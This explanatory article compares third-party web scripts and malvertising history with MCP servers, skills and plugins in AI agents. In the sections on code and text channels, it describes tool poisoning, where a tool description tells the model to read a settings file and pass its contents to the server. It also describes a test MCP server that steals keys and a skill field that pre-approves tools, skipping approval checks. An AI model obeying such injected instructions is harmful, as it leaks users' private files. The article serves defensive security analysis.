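# Third-party tools and plugins in AI agents: what the history of third-party web scripts predicts

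## How web pages and AI agents load outside code

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands or sending messages. Few agents come with everything their users want, so most accept add-ons, which anybody can write. A developer might give a coding agent a connection to a bug tracker, a set of instructions for filling in PDF forms and a tool that queries a database, each from a different author. The agent usually runs all of these add-ons with the user's permissions.

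Websites made a similar choice around 2000, when they began to run scripts that other companies served. A news site might load its visitor counter from one company and its advertisements from another. Problems with this arrangement have had about 25 years to appear, so its history is a reasonable place to look for predictions about agents. In both cases, the first party is the site or agent the user chose, and a third party is anyone else whose code or content it loads.

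### The script tag

A web page is a text file that a browser downloads and turns into what the visitor sees. The file can contain small programs in the language JavaScript, and it can also contain a tag that points to a program kept somewhere else. A draft from the IETF, the body that publishes the internet's technical standards, has a typical specimen:

`<script src="https://example.com/library.js"></script>`

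Suppose a shop puts this line in its checkout page. A customer's browser requests the page from the shop's server. When the browser reaches the tag, it requests the file library.js from example.com and runs it. On the customer's next visit, the browser requests the file again unless it reuses a recently saved copy. The request to example.com doesn't go through the shop's server, which never receives the file. So example.com can send a different file tomorrow, or a different one to each customer, and the shop may not find out.

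The script's permissions depend on the page that loads it, not the server it came from. According to MDN's *HTMLScriptElement*, part of a standard reference for web developers, the script can do anything the site's own code can do. On a checkout page, that includes reading the card number as the customer types it.

The shop could instead download the library once and serve its own copy. Nikiforakis, Invernizzi and colleagues compared the two methods in *You Are What You Include* (2012) and judged the copy safer, because the developer can inspect the code and control exactly what visitors receive. But somebody has to update the copy by hand, and visitors have to download it even if their browsers already hold an identical file from a popular host. The extra download mattered more in 2012, when most browsers still shared saved files between sites. Copying also fails when the library loads more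 code from elsewhere as it runs. Google Analytics, a widely used visitor counter, did this, and sites installed it by pasting in a few lines of JavaScript that wrote a new script tag into the page.

The remote tag gives the provider complete control over what visitors get, and anyone who breaks into the provider's server gains the same control. Nikiforakis and colleagues define a site's security perimeter as the set of machines whose compromise would let an attacker control the code on the site. Each new provider adds at least one machine to this set, and the shop has little say in how well its owner maintains it.

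### The same-origin policy and the iframe

In most other respects, browsers keep sites well apart through the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of scheme (http or https), host and port in a web address. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* gives the example of http://example.com and https://example.com, which have different origins because their schemes differ. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the finished standard, explains that browsers use the origin as a scope of authority and isolate content from different origins so that the operator of a malicious site cannot interfere with a benign one. For example, a dubious games site open in one tab cannot read the balance from a bank's site open in another.

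web.dev's *same origin policy* gives the general rule that a page may embed material from another origin but may not read it. An iframe is a tag that displays a complete second page inside a rectangle in the first, and sites often use it for maps and videos. The embedded page's scripts run, but because that page keeps its own origin, neither page's scripts can read the other page. If the shop had put example.com's code in an iframe, the code could have drawn anything inside the rectangle but could not have read the card number.

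The policy also allows a page to embed a script from another origin. The browser runs the script as part of the shop's page, with the shop's origin, so the policy treats it as the shop's own code. The policy also does little to stop the script from sending away what it has read. According to W3C, one origin may broadly send information to another, but receiving it is restricted, because banning sending would also mean banning links between sites.

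Sites could in principle put many outside scripts in iframes, but a visitor counter has to see what visitors do on the page, and it can't do that from inside an iframe. A script outside an iframe is still confined to the browser, which acts as a sandbox, an environment that limits what code can read, change or contact. Unless the browser has a flaw, a hostile script cannot search the files on the visitor's disk or start other programs.

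### A session with an MCP server

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the closest equivalent to the script tag for agents. It is an open standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. In July 2026, the project that maintains MCP reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent. Despite the name, many MCP servers run on the user's own computer. The user downloads a local server, and the agent starts it. A remote server runs on its operator's machines, and the agent reaches it over the internet. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes a local server that gives access to the user's files and a remote one from Sentry, an error-tracking service.

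The same overview describes an example session with a server that provides a weather tool. The user has already put the server's address, or the command that starts it, into the agent's settings. In older versions of the protocol, the agent and the server began with a handshake, but since July 2026 every request is self-contained, so the agent can send one without a handshake.

1. The agent sends the server a request named `tools/list`.
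2. The server replies with an entry for each tool. The weather tool's entry has a name, `weather_current`, a tool description in ordinary English ("Get current weather information for any location worldwide") and an input schema, which is a formal statement that the tool needs a location and will also accept a choice of units.
3. The agent combines the entries from all the servers it has connected to and makes them available in the model's context, the text that the model reads before it produces its next output. (With many servers, it can load entries as they become relevant.)
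4. The user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model responds with a tool call, consisting of the tool's name and the arguments to pass to it.
5. The agent forwards the call. The server runs its code and sends back a line of text: 68°F, partly cloudy, light winds from the west.
6. The agent adds that line to the context, and the model reads it and answers the user.

The model does not normally receive the server's code. It picks a tool by its description, which the server's author wrote, and the protocol does not check whether that description matches what the code does. The July 2026 specification, the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires agents to distrust the optional annotations about a tool's behaviour unless they come from a trusted server. It also recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, so developers can build agents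 that call tools without a person's approval.

The model reads tool descriptions from different MCP servers together in one context. Similarly, JavaScript libraries from different companies run in the same web page and share one set of names. Nikiforakis and colleagues point out that this lets a malicious library steal data from the others.

### Skills and plugins

A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. It needs no server. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the command-line agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, among the products that support the format.

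A skill is a folder that must contain one file, SKILL.md. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires this file to open with a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024, followed by instructions in any format. The folder can also hold scripts for the agent to run, reference documents and templates. Agents load these contents in stages to save space in the context. When an agent starts, it reads only the name and description of each installed skill, roughly 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or piece of a word). If the user then asks for help with a PDF form, the agent matches the request to the description of a PDF skill and loads the whole of that skill's SKILL.md. The agent opens a script such as extract.py only when the instructions tell it to run that script.

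An experimental field in SKILL.md lets the skill's author list pre-approved tools for the skill to use. Support varies between agents, but where the field works, someone the user may not know is proposing which of the user's approval checks to skip.

A plugin is a bundle that adds skills, MCP servers or other extensions to an agent in one step. After installation, its skills load and its servers answer requests in the same way as those installed separately. However, a single approval can bring in several tools, possibly from several authors. Users often find plugins, skills and servers in a marketplace, a public catalogue they can install from.

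### Code and text

An outside tool can act on a user through the code it executes and through the text that the model reads.

The code channel is the familiar one, because a local MCP server is an ordinary program. By default it runs with the same privileges as the agent that started it, which are usually the user's own. It may be able to act before the model calls a tool. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* includes an example of a start-up command that launches a package and also uploads the user's private SSH key, a file that grants access to other computers. The guidance recommends running local servers in a sandbox, and it requires agents that offer one-click installation to show a consent screen with the full command.

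Researchers at the security firm Kaspersky tested the code channel in a laboratory and described the results on Securelist. They built an MCP server with three plausible tools for software developers, installed it on a test machine and connected it to the code editor Cursor. While the tools produced the advertised reports, the server searched the project and system folders for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It sent what it found to an outside address in requests that looked like traffic to GitHub, the code-hosting site. The server's own code carried out the theft, so the attack didn't need to trick the model, and it read files that no browser script could have read.

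Skills use the same channel when they include scripts, which run with the agent's permissions. Liu and colleagues compare five kinds of add-on and classify only browser extensions as running code in a sandbox. They list full code execution for the other four, which are MCP servers, skills, code editor plugins, and packages from npm, the main registry of JavaScript libraries.

The text channel has no real equivalent in the script tag, because a browser displays a paragraph without executing it. A language model takes its instructions as text, and it receives tool descriptions, tool results and skill files as text in the same context as the user's request. It may therefore follow a sentence from an outside source as if the user had written it. This is called prompt injection, or tool poisoning if the sentence is in a tool's own description. For example, the weather server's description could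 include an instruction to send the contents of a certain settings file along with the location. A model that follows the instruction will open the file with its own file-reading tool and pass the contents to the server as an argument. A remote server could get the file this way without running any code on the user's machine.

So the harm that text can do depends on the permissions of the agent that reads it. It can do far more through an agent that can run any command than through one that can only look up the weather. Skills combine the two channels. Badhe, Chung and Tiwari (2026), in *Agent Skill Security*, stress that a skill influences both the model's reasoning and the code that runs. In their account, the model chooses between skills by reading their descriptions and requested permissions, without seeing the workflow it is about to start.

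### What can change after installation

Checking an add-on is of limited use if its author can replace it the next day. The usual way to detect a replacement is with a cryptographic hash, a short string of fixed length that a standard calculation produces from a file. The example in W3Schools' *HTML &lt;script&gt; crossorigin Attribute*, for a version of the jQuery library, is 64 characters long and begins "q8i/X+965". The same file always gives the same hash, changing even one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches the hash of the first. Anyone who has kept a file's hash can therefore tell whether a later copy is identical, but not whether the original was safe.

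Browsers can compare hashes for script tags through a feature called Subresource Integrity, and Content Security Policy lets a site list where its scripts may come from. Hashes work just as well on a skill folder or a downloaded MCP server, since those are files. A remote server is harder to verify because its code stays on the operator's machines, so the agent can at most hash the descriptions it receives. The protocol also explicitly allows the list of tools to change over time. Schneider, in *Why MCP security is different*, notes that a malicious operator can switch the descriptions at will or on a timer, while a local server changes through a package update, which users have a chance to inspect, though few do.

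| | Script tag | MCP server | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who fetches it | The visitor's browser | Local: the user or an installer. Remote: the agent requests the tool list, and the code stays with the operator | The user or an installer |
| When | On each visit, unless the browser has a recent copy | Local: at installation or update. Remote: the agent fetches the tool list on connecting and can refresh it later | At installation or update; the agent then reads the files in stages |
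| With what privileges | Those of the page, inside the browser | Local: usually the user's own, unless a sandbox limits them. Remote: the operator's own machines, plus any accounts the user has connected | Those of the agent |
| Can the content change later? | Yes, on any visit | Local: yes, through an update. Remote: yes, at any time | Yes, through an update; its scripts may also download new material when they run |

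## How many outsiders a web page trusts: measurements from 2001 to 2025

Few sites load only one outside script, and an outside script can load more scripts from other companies. An inclusion graph shows these connections, with an arrow from each site, script or tool to every outside party it loads from. A page's trusted set is every party you can reach by following the arrows from that page.

Kumar, Ma and colleagues give an example in *Security Challenges in an Increasingly Tangled Web* (2017). Suppose the New York Times loads an advertising script from DoubleClick, Google's ad service, and DoubleClick then loads content from another ad company, SmartAdServer. The newspaper trusts DoubleClick explicitly, because it put DoubleClick's script on the page. It trusts SmartAdServer implicitly, and may never have heard of it. Both companies are in the page's trusted set.

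Some third parties can do more harm to a page than others. A script that runs directly in the page is far more dangerous than one confined to an iframe. Someone who takes over an image host can only change a picture, though that can still deceive people, for example with a fake login notice.

### The chance that at least one host fails

Suppose a page runs scripts from n hosts, and each host has a probability p of being compromised in a given year. A single host stays safe with probability 1 − p. If the hosts are independent, all of them stay safe with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one is compromised is

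1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody knows the true value of p. If it is 1%, for example, a page with 5 hosts has a chance of 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%, and a page with 295 hosts has a chance of 1 − 0.99^295, or 94.8%. The most exposed site that Nikiforakis and colleagues found in 2012 had 295 hosts. Most of the sites they studied loaded scripts from 15 hosts or fewer.

| Chance per host | 5 hosts | 15 hosts | 295 hosts |
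|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 25.6% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 14.0% | 94.8% |

While the total is small, it grows almost in proportion to the number of hosts, so tripling the hosts roughly triples the risk.

The formula assumes that hosts fail independently, but they often share an owner or a supplier. Kumar and colleagues found that Google controlled eight of the ten outside domains that sites loaded most often. The five largest CDNs, which host files for many websites, served content to 60% of the top million sites. If hosts tend to fail together, the formula overstates the risk to any one page. If all 295 hosts ran on one server with a 1% risk of failure, the page's risk would also be 1%. But a shared failure affects every site that depends on the same supplier at the same time.

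The formula also gives every host the same p. In practice some companies look after their servers much better than others.

### The 10,000 most popular sites in 2012

Nikiforakis and colleagues started with the 10,000 most popular sites according to Alexa, a company that ranked websites by traffic. They used Bing to find up to 500 popular pages on each site and visited about 3.3 million pages. Their automated browser ran the code on every page because simply downloading the pages would have missed script tags added by other scripts.

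At least one remote script appeared on 88.45% of the sites. The 8,439,799 recorded inclusions pointed to 20,225 different hosts, but were distributed very unevenly. Google Analytics' main script was on 68.37% of the sites, and Google supplied five of the ten most common scripts.

To find out how sites had reached that point, the researchers used archive.org, which keeps old copies of web pages. They picked one page per site, favouring pages with many remote scripts and many archived copies, and compared one copy per year from 2000 to 2010. In 2001, 24.48% of the sites with usable copies had added at least one remote script since the previous copy. The share was then around 30% until 2006 and rose to 45.46% in 2010. The average number of new domains per page also rose, from 1.41 in 2001 to 2.10 in 2010.

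The early figures are less reliable than the later ones because the archive had usable copies of only 1,744 of the 10,000 sites in 2001, compared with 8,080 in 2010. The sample also includes only sites that had survived and become popular by the time of the study. The percentages measure turnover as well as growth, because a site that replaced one script with another counted as having a new inclusion. But turnover also makes it harder for a site to vet its providers. By 2010, a list of approved scripts would have been out of date within a year at nearly half of these sites.

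### How well the providers kept their servers

Nikiforakis and colleagues also tried to measure which hosts were likely to be weak. They had no access to the providers' machines, so they built a maintenance score from signs that an attacker could see from outside. These included:

- whether the domain's registration was current
- whether the web server software was out of date
- whether the host's encryption certificate was valid and its encryption strong
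- whether the site used the standard protective settings for cookies and against common attacks.

The researchers set the weights by hand because there was no data to learn them from. They then checked the score on four groups of sites from the top 10,000. The score was around 60 or less for 57% of the sites that attackers had defaced, 41% of those with a known script-injection attack, 17% of a random group and under 4% of US banks. This is decent evidence that the score is related to a site's security, though the score isn't a probability of compromise.

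Over 60% of poorly kept sites loaded scripts from the worst-scoring providers, compared with less than 12% of well-kept sites. But about one in four of the inclusions on well-kept sites still came from low-scoring providers. The providers that the researchers picked out included the advertising company Criteo, whose server still accepted weak encryption, and the marketing platform levexis.com, whose certificate was invalid. Criteo served scripts to 117 of the 10,000 sites, including eBay's German site, and levexis.com's customers included the travel site lastminute.com.

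The one-in-four figure probably rests on few sites. The researchers set the threshold for "high maintenance" at 150 points, and fewer than 100 of the roughly 7,200 sites in their four test groups scored above 120. The direction is still plausible, because a company can control how it runs its own servers but has to accept an advertising partner's servers as they are.

### Script tags that point to the wrong place

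During the crawl, Nikiforakis and colleagues came across four kinds of mistake that let an attacker supply a site's scripts without breaking into anything.

**Local and private addresses.** The researchers found 133 script tags that pointed to "localhost", a name that always means the computer making the request. A developer had presumably tested the page on a machine that also held the script, then published it without changing the tag. Each visitor's browser looks for the script on the visitor's own computer. If several people share that computer, any of them can run a small server that answers the request with malicious code. In 131 of the 133 cases, they wouldn't need administrator rights, because the tag named a port that ordinary users may open. Other tags pointed to private addresses such as 192.168.2.2, which exist only on the visitor's local network, so an attacker in the same café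 or office could answer. The affected sites included those of Call of Duty, a game series, and Akamai, a large CDN.

**Expired domains.** When a script provider closes and lets its domain lapse, the sites that used it often keep the tag. Nothing visibly breaks, but whoever registers the domain next can serve scripts to those sites. The researchers found 56 script-hosting domains that anyone could register, in use on 47 of the top 10,000 sites. They registered two of them for 15 days. The first, blogtools.us, had belonged to a service for making news feeds and received 80,466 visits. The gold-price site goldprice.org still requested a script from it. The second, hbotapadmin.com, had belonged to the television network HBO and received 4,615 visits. HBO's own pages still requested it more than a year after it lapsed. The researchers recorded where each request came from and replied only with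 an error page that explained the experiment.

**Stale IP addresses.** Of the 10,000 sites, 299 loaded scripts from a numerical address instead of a domain name. Three months after the crawl, the researchers revisited these pages and found 39 addresses that the pages still used but that no longer supplied a script. No web server answered at 35 of them. An attacker would have to obtain the exact address, which is much harder than registering a domain. This is therefore probably the least useful of the four mistakes to attackers.

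Six of the 56 available domains were spelling errors. The researchers registered one of them, googlesyndicatio.com, a Google advertising domain missing its last letter, after finding it on an Italian newspaper's site. In 15 days it drew 163,188 unique visitors from 21,830 pages on 1,185 domains. Many of these were Brazilian blogs whose writers had apparently copied the same faulty snippet from one another. Attackers had already used this method. The researchers also found the misspelling worldofwaircraft.com in a script tag, and in January 2012 Google's list of dangerous sites showed that this domain had spread malware.

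An assumed p of 1% a year would be far too low for the hosts in these experiments. Taking control of one cost the price of a domain registration and didn't involve the site that carried the tag. The visitor numbers also show that small sites can matter, because one copied error can connect a thousand of them to the same stranger.

The mistakes are much rarer where developers ship copies of their scripts. Guan (2025), in *An Empirical Study of JavaScript Inclusion Security Issues in Chrome Extensions*, looked for the same four mistakes in 36,324 extensions. An extension reaches the user as a package of files, much as a skill does. About 96% of the 723,798 script inclusions Guan found came from files inside the package. Only 22 inclusions were open to attack through these mistakes: 19 pointed to the user's own machine, two to expired domains and one to a stale IP address. But local copies can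 have flaws of their own, and nearly 22% of the extensions contained at least one library version with a known vulnerability.

### Parties that the site did not choose

Nikiforakis and colleagues counted all of a site's script hosts together, whether the site or another script had loaded them. Kumar and colleagues separated the two cases by recording which request had caused which. In October 2016, they loaded the front pages of 944,000 of the million most popular sites in a modified version of Google's Chromium browser. The median site loaded 73 files, 23 of them from outside, and used nine outside domains. An earlier study of the 20,000 most popular sites had found that 30% of files came from other domains in 2011, and by 2016 the majority did.

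A third of the sites loaded at least one file from an implicitly trusted party. About half of these files were images, but 9% of all sites, and 13% of the top 100,000, ran scripts from such parties. The implicitly trusted files had a median depth of 3, where a file requested by the page itself has depth 1, so there were typically two intermediaries between the page and the file. On the front page of the Los Angeles Times, 64 files came from 44 domains that the newspaper hadn't directly included.

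Ikram, Kaafar and colleagues (2019), in *The Chain of Implicit Trust*, applied the same crawling method to the 200,000 most popular sites. They found that 49.7% of sites loaded content they had not directly chosen, and 49.5% loaded scripts they had not directly chosen. Kumar and colleagues' figure for scripts was 9%, and two years of growth can't easily explain so large a gap. Different definitions probably account for much of it. Ikram and colleagues treated any two different domain names as different parties. Kumar and colleagues tried to exclude files that a company loads from its own servers, but missed some cases, such as Facebook loading pictures from its own second domain. Depending on the definition, somewhere between a third and a half of popular sites relied on parties they hadn't picked. The share that ran such parties' scripts is much less certain.

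About 85% of sites had chains with fewer than three levels. The longest chain, on the Russian news site rg.ru, had 38 levels, but it alternated between only two companies, an ad provider and an IT firm. Because a long chain can involve so few parties, the number of parties a site trusts is a better guide to its exposure than the depth of its chain. *Measuring and Analysing the Chain of Implicit Trust* (Ikram, Masood and colleagues, 2020), the longer version of the study, found that ad domains supplied 23.1% of the files at level 1, 37.3% at level 2 and 46.2% at level 3.

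To find out how many of these parties were dangerous, Ikram and colleagues looked up each of the 68,828 third-party domains on VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of 68 security tools. They classed a domain as suspicious if at least ten tools flagged it. Only 1.2% of the domains counted as suspicious, but 73% of the sites loaded something from at least one of them.

The compromise formula shows how odd that is. If a site had chosen nine outside domains at random from a pool in which 1.2% were suspicious, the chance of including a suspicious one would have been 1 − 0.988^9, or about 10%. But sites mostly choose the same few providers, so a single flagged provider can account for most of the reach.

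In this case the provider was google-analytics.com. At the time of the crawl it was loading material from sf-helper.net, a domain known for distributing adware and spyware, and 51 of the 68 tools flagged it. Ikram and colleagues first thought this was an error, and they never found out why it had happened. When they checked again in October 2018, Google Analytics had stopped loading the material. Treating Google Analytics as harmless cuts the number of exposed sites by 63%, which would leave a little over a quarter of all sites in the study. The 73% is therefore a poor estimate of how many sites were serving malware, especially as "suspicious" also covered lesser faults, such as sending private data without encryption. It is much better evidence of how many sites one popular provider's bad choice can affect.

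Suspicious material was most common at level 1 of the graph, where it appeared on 61.3% of sites, compared with 5.2% at level 2 and 1.3% at level 3. The level 2 figure was higher for news sites (13.4%), probably because they carry so much advertising. But the deeper scripts behaved worse. When Ikram and colleagues ran 7,166 suspicious scripts on isolated test machines, the median script from level 1 made 2 requests, while the median script from level 4 or deeper made 30. Nearly all the scripts also placed files on the test machine. Of the files that the researchers could examine, over 98% were adware or programs that fake clicks on advertisements, and about 0.5% were trojans, malware disguised as something useful.

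A site can remove a suspicious script that it loads directly. To remove one at level 2, it has to drop the level 1 provider that loads it, and the site may depend on that provider for income.

### What the counts miss

All of these figures come from visits to a page at a particular time from a particular place, and the outside domains a page loads from vary with both. Kumar and colleagues loaded 1,000 sites every hour for five days, and the first visit revealed only 57% of the outside domains they eventually saw. Casale Media, an ad company, loaded content from 65 other domains, and even the three most common appeared only 5 to 7% of the time, so anyone who inspected a page once would probably have missed them.

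The third parties a page trusts also depend on where the visitor is. In *Where You Are Changes What You Get*, Chouaki, Agarwal and Siby (2026) visited the same 10,000 globally popular sites from computers in Algeria, Germany, India, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. They visited each page three times and counted only what appeared every time, so that they wouldn't mistake random variation for a difference between countries. Nearly a quarter of the third-party script inclusions still depended on the visitor's country. For any two of the countries, 15 to 18% of the sites loaded sets of trackers that didn't overlap at all. A site's security team in California may therefore be checking different third parties from the ones the site loads for customers in Algiers.

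The most recent broad count is the 2025 edition of Web Almanac's *Third Parties*, part of an annual survey based on HTTP Archive crawls. At least 90% of pages used one or more third parties, slightly fewer than the year before. The median inclusion chain had a depth of 3. The longest reached 2,285, which is more likely to be a loop like the one on rg.ru than a chain of 2,285 different companies. Web Almanac builds these chains from domain names, so one company can appear more than once in a chain.

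The median number of third-party domains per page fell in 2025, with a marked drop among the most popular sites. Over the same period, the median number of third-party requests rose to 83 per page on desktop computers. The fall in domains is not clear evidence that sites trust fewer outsiders, because two increasingly common techniques hide third parties from this kind of crawl.

In CNAME cloaking, a site uses a DNS record to point a name under its own domain, such as metrics.example.com, to a tracking company's server. The tracking company answers the request, but both the browser and the crawler register it as a request to example.com. In server-side tracking, the visitor's browser sends data to an intermediary that the site runs under its own domain, and the intermediary passes the data on to services such as Google Analytics. This second transfer runs from server to server, so nothing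 in the browser reveals it. Web Almanac counts both arrangements as first-party content and therefore describes its figures as a lower bound. Its crawler also doesn't scroll or click, so it misses third parties that load only after those actions.

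## Malicious advertising and the resale of page space

Advertising accounts for much of the content that sites load from parties they didn't choose. Advertising companies buy space on a page and often resell it while the page is still loading, and the last buyer supplies the code. Malvertising is the use of this market to deliver malware or scams through legitimate sites.

### From the publisher to an unknown buyer

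Suppose a games site wants to earn money from a banner at the top of its page. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Knowing Your Enemy*, describe how an advert gets there:

1. The site's owner, known as the publisher, signs up with an ad network or an ad exchange, a company that matches publishers with advertisers. The publisher pastes the company's ad tag, a short piece of HTML or JavaScript, into the page.
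2. When a visitor opens the page, the tag makes the browser request an advert. The exchange can use what it knows about the visitor, such as location and browsing history, to decide what to show.
3. The exchange auctions this single view of the banner, called an impression, among its buyers.
4. The winner may be an advertiser, but it may also be another ad network that wants to resell the space. In that case the browser receives the second network's ad tag, which starts another request and often another auction.
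5. Step 4 can repeat several times. The last buyer sends the browser an image, a script or both.

Ad networks resell page space to increase their revenue. *The Dark Alleys of Madison Avenue* (Zarras, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2014) explains that a network buys impressions like an advertiser, then auctions them like a publisher.

Each resale weakens the vetting. A large exchange may check its own buyers carefully, but when it sells to another network it passes on only that network's tag, and the advert goes straight from the last buyer to the visitor's browser. An attacker therefore has to get past only the most lenient network within reach, and the number within reach grows quickly with each resale. If an exchange resells to 20 networks and each of those resells to 20 more, a publisher that deals only with the exchange has opened its page to 421 companies.

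Real chains can be long. The Wall Street Journal reported that a malicious advert appeared beside a stream of *Doctor Who* on the website of the British broadcaster UKTV. The security firm RiskIQ said the advert had passed through 17 web addresses before it reached the Rubicon Project, an advertising company.

Like any other script in the page, the ad tag has the page's full rights. It usually puts the advert in an iframe, but the publisher relies on the ad network to do that. Edge (2009), in *All the malware that's fit to print*, points out that publishers often can't see every advert on their own site and may first hear of a bad one from a complaint.

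### The New York Times in September 2009

One weekend in September 2009, some readers of the New York Times website saw a warning that their computers had viruses. The warning came from an advert, and the "fix" it offered was malware for Windows.

The buyer had posed as Vonage, an internet telephone company that had advertised on the site before. According to TechSpot's *New York Times website victim of ad scam*, the campaign showed ordinary product adverts for a week, and the virus warnings replaced them over the weekend. The newspaper's advertising team had approved the campaign and, thinking the buyer was Vonage, let it deliver the adverts from an outside company's server that nobody at the paper had vetted. Whoever controlled that server could change the adverts without asking the newspaper again.

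The New York Times was slow to find the cause. Its chief technology officer, Marc Frons, said that staff first suspected an ad network and that the problem was "sporadic and difficult to reproduce" (IEEE Spectrum, *New York Times Web Site Helps Accidentally Spread Malware*). The newspaper afterwards banned advertisers from using unfamiliar outside companies to deliver adverts.

No resale was involved in this case, so a publisher that sold all its space directly would still have been exposed. Inspecting the code might not have helped much either. Edge notes that the top-level code contained nothing particularly suspicious, unless the reader knew that the domain it pointed to, tradenton.com, didn't belong to a legitimate ad company.

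### How many adverts were malicious

Li and colleagues made one of the first large measurements of malicious advertising. From June to September 2011, their automated browser loaded the home pages of the 90,000 most popular sites every three days, refreshing each page three times to get different adverts. It identified itself as Internet Explorer 6, an old browser that attackers often targeted. About 53,100 of the home pages carried advertising content.

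The researchers recorded the chain of addresses behind each advert and checked every address with two scanners, Google Safe Browsing and Microsoft Forefront, which flagged 286 pages. They then trained their own detector, MadTracer, on the flagged chains. It examined three neighbouring addresses at a time, using features such as how common each domain was, how long its registration lasted and whether it had a known role in advertising. On another month of data, from October, MadTracer flagged 617 more cases of affected pages, about a tenth of which were false alarms.

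The researchers concluded that over 1% of the home pages with adverts led to malvertising at least once in about four months, so the risk on any one visit was much lower. The figure also includes click fraud, which mainly harms advertisers because a page secretly sends visitors to their adverts so that somebody can collect the fee.

Zarras and colleagues counted adverts instead of pages, collecting 673,596 different adverts over three months. The adverts came from popular, unpopular and randomly chosen sites, and from sites that an antivirus company had previously seen behaving maliciously. They ran the adverts' code in an emulated browser, sent any downloads to VirusTotal and looked up the domains on 49 blacklists. They found 6,601 incidents, or about 1% of the adverts.

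That figure could be too high or too low. The sites with a bad history may have raised it, and adverts that evaded detection by the crawler would have lowered it. Nearly three quarters of the incidents were adverts from domains on more than five blacklists, which is weaker evidence than observing malicious behaviour directly. The researchers obtained a malicious program in only 68 incidents.

Visitors were no safer on well-known sites. The 10,000 most popular sites showed 76.6% of all the adverts and 82.3% of the malicious ones. The risk depended much more on which ad network supplied the advert. At some networks, over a third of the adverts were malicious, while others served none that the researchers could detect. Most of the bad networks were small, but one supplied almost 3% of all the adverts in the study.

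Both studies found signs that resale helped attackers. In Li and colleagues' data, malicious chains averaged 8.11 addresses, compared with 3.59 for all advertising chains, and 64% of the malicious chains passed through more than one ad network. DoubleClick, Google's ad exchange, appeared in 101 malicious chains but linked directly to a malicious address in only 8. In Zarras and colleagues' data, page space was auctioned up to 15 times for a harmless advert and up to 30 times for a malicious one. The last auctions in the longest chains typically involved only networks that the researchers had already caught serving malicious adverts.

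The DoubleClick figure is probably the best evidence, because it shows attackers reaching a large exchange's publishers through smaller networks. The chain lengths are harder to interpret, because attackers add their own redirects, which lengthen a chain without any resale, and because chains of more than 15 auctions accounted for only 2% of the malicious adverts.

This kind of resale is not yet common in agents. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) found only 226 servers that returned adverts among 101,363 open MCP endpoints, and on about half of those 226, the server's operator had placed the adverts itself.

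### Cloaking

Cloaking means showing reviewers a harmless advert and victims a malicious one. The attackers at the New York Times ran the harmless advert first and switched to the malicious one later. Other attackers choose what to show each visitor, and those behind a campaign that Li and colleagues followed in summer 2011 did so at every stage.

The campaign affected 65 publisher pages, including the home page of freeonlinegames.com. That site's ad tag led through Google and DoubleClick to adsloader.com, a fake ad network with a name very close to that of a real company, adloader.com. The fake network displayed an ordinary picture and added a hidden iframe, which sent the browser through a second domain to a fake virus scanner. Each stage had its own filters:

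- adsloader.com redirected only Internet Explorer users, and never the same IP address twice. It also did nothing if the request lacked the usual record of which page it came from.
- The second domain sent nothing malicious to certain ranges of addresses, such as those of Amazon's data centres, where a security scanner might run.
- The fake scanner attacked only Internet Explorer 6.

A reviewer who reloaded the page would therefore have seen only the picture. The attackers also rotated through more than 24 ad networks, 16 redirecting domains and 84 fake scanners. Google Safe Browsing caught 4 of the redirecting domains and 11 of the scanners, but none of the ad networks.

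By 2017 cloaking had become more elaborate. Confiant's *Uncovering 2017's Largest Malvertising Operation* (2018) describes a group it named Zirconium, which bought about a billion ad views in 2017. (Confiant sells protection against malicious adverts.) Zirconium created 28 fake advertising agencies, each with its own website, servers and social media posts. At least one had an invented chief executive with a LinkedIn profile. The group used 20 of the agencies and let the other eight build up a history so that they could replace any that a platform banned. Its adverts redirected people to fake Flash updates and to pages that imitated virus warnings. AdGuard's *Fake ad consortium generated 1 billion malvertising impressions last year* reports that the adverts appeared on 62% of a sample of 600 ad-funded sites during one week in December 2017.

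Most of the billion views were harmless, because Zirconium attacked only when the visitor looked like a real person. Its scripts checked how many processor cores the device had and whether the browser could use 3D graphics, since the rented machines that run scanners often have few visible cores and no graphics chip. They also looked for features that only Chrome has, to detect scanners that were labeled as a different browser.

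Cloaking costs attackers money because they pay for views that come to nothing. Filtering on the attacker's server wastes many views but is hard for researchers to detect. Filtering in the browser wastes fewer, but anyone who inspects the advert can read the code. Zirconium moved towards browser filtering in October 2017, and Confiant thinks it did so to earn more from each view. The operator of a remote MCP server could also filter requests on the server.

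### What the ad networks tried

Ad networks responded by scanning adverts, checking buyers and putting adverts in frames.

The large differences between networks in Zarras and colleagues' data are some evidence that scanning works. They could also mean that attackers avoid the strict networks and use the lenient ones, in which case better scanning at one network mostly sends malicious adverts to others. Zarras and colleagues suggested a shared blacklist, so that an advert rejected by one network couldn't go to the next, and temporary bans from resale for networks that let malicious adverts through. Even the largest networks still miss a lot of bad adverts. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026), a study of deceptive adverts disguised as news articles, found that Taboola and Outbrain served most of them but that Google and Microsoft promoted some too.

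Checks on ad buyers did little to stop Zirconium. Its agencies made direct deals with 16 ad platforms, partly because the industry is used to dealing with small, obscure agencies.

Most of the adverts that Zarras and colleagues collected were in iframes, which stopped them from reading the publisher's page. The adverts could still redirect the whole browser tab to another address. An optional iframe setting called the sandbox attribute would have prevented this, but none of the sites in the study used it.

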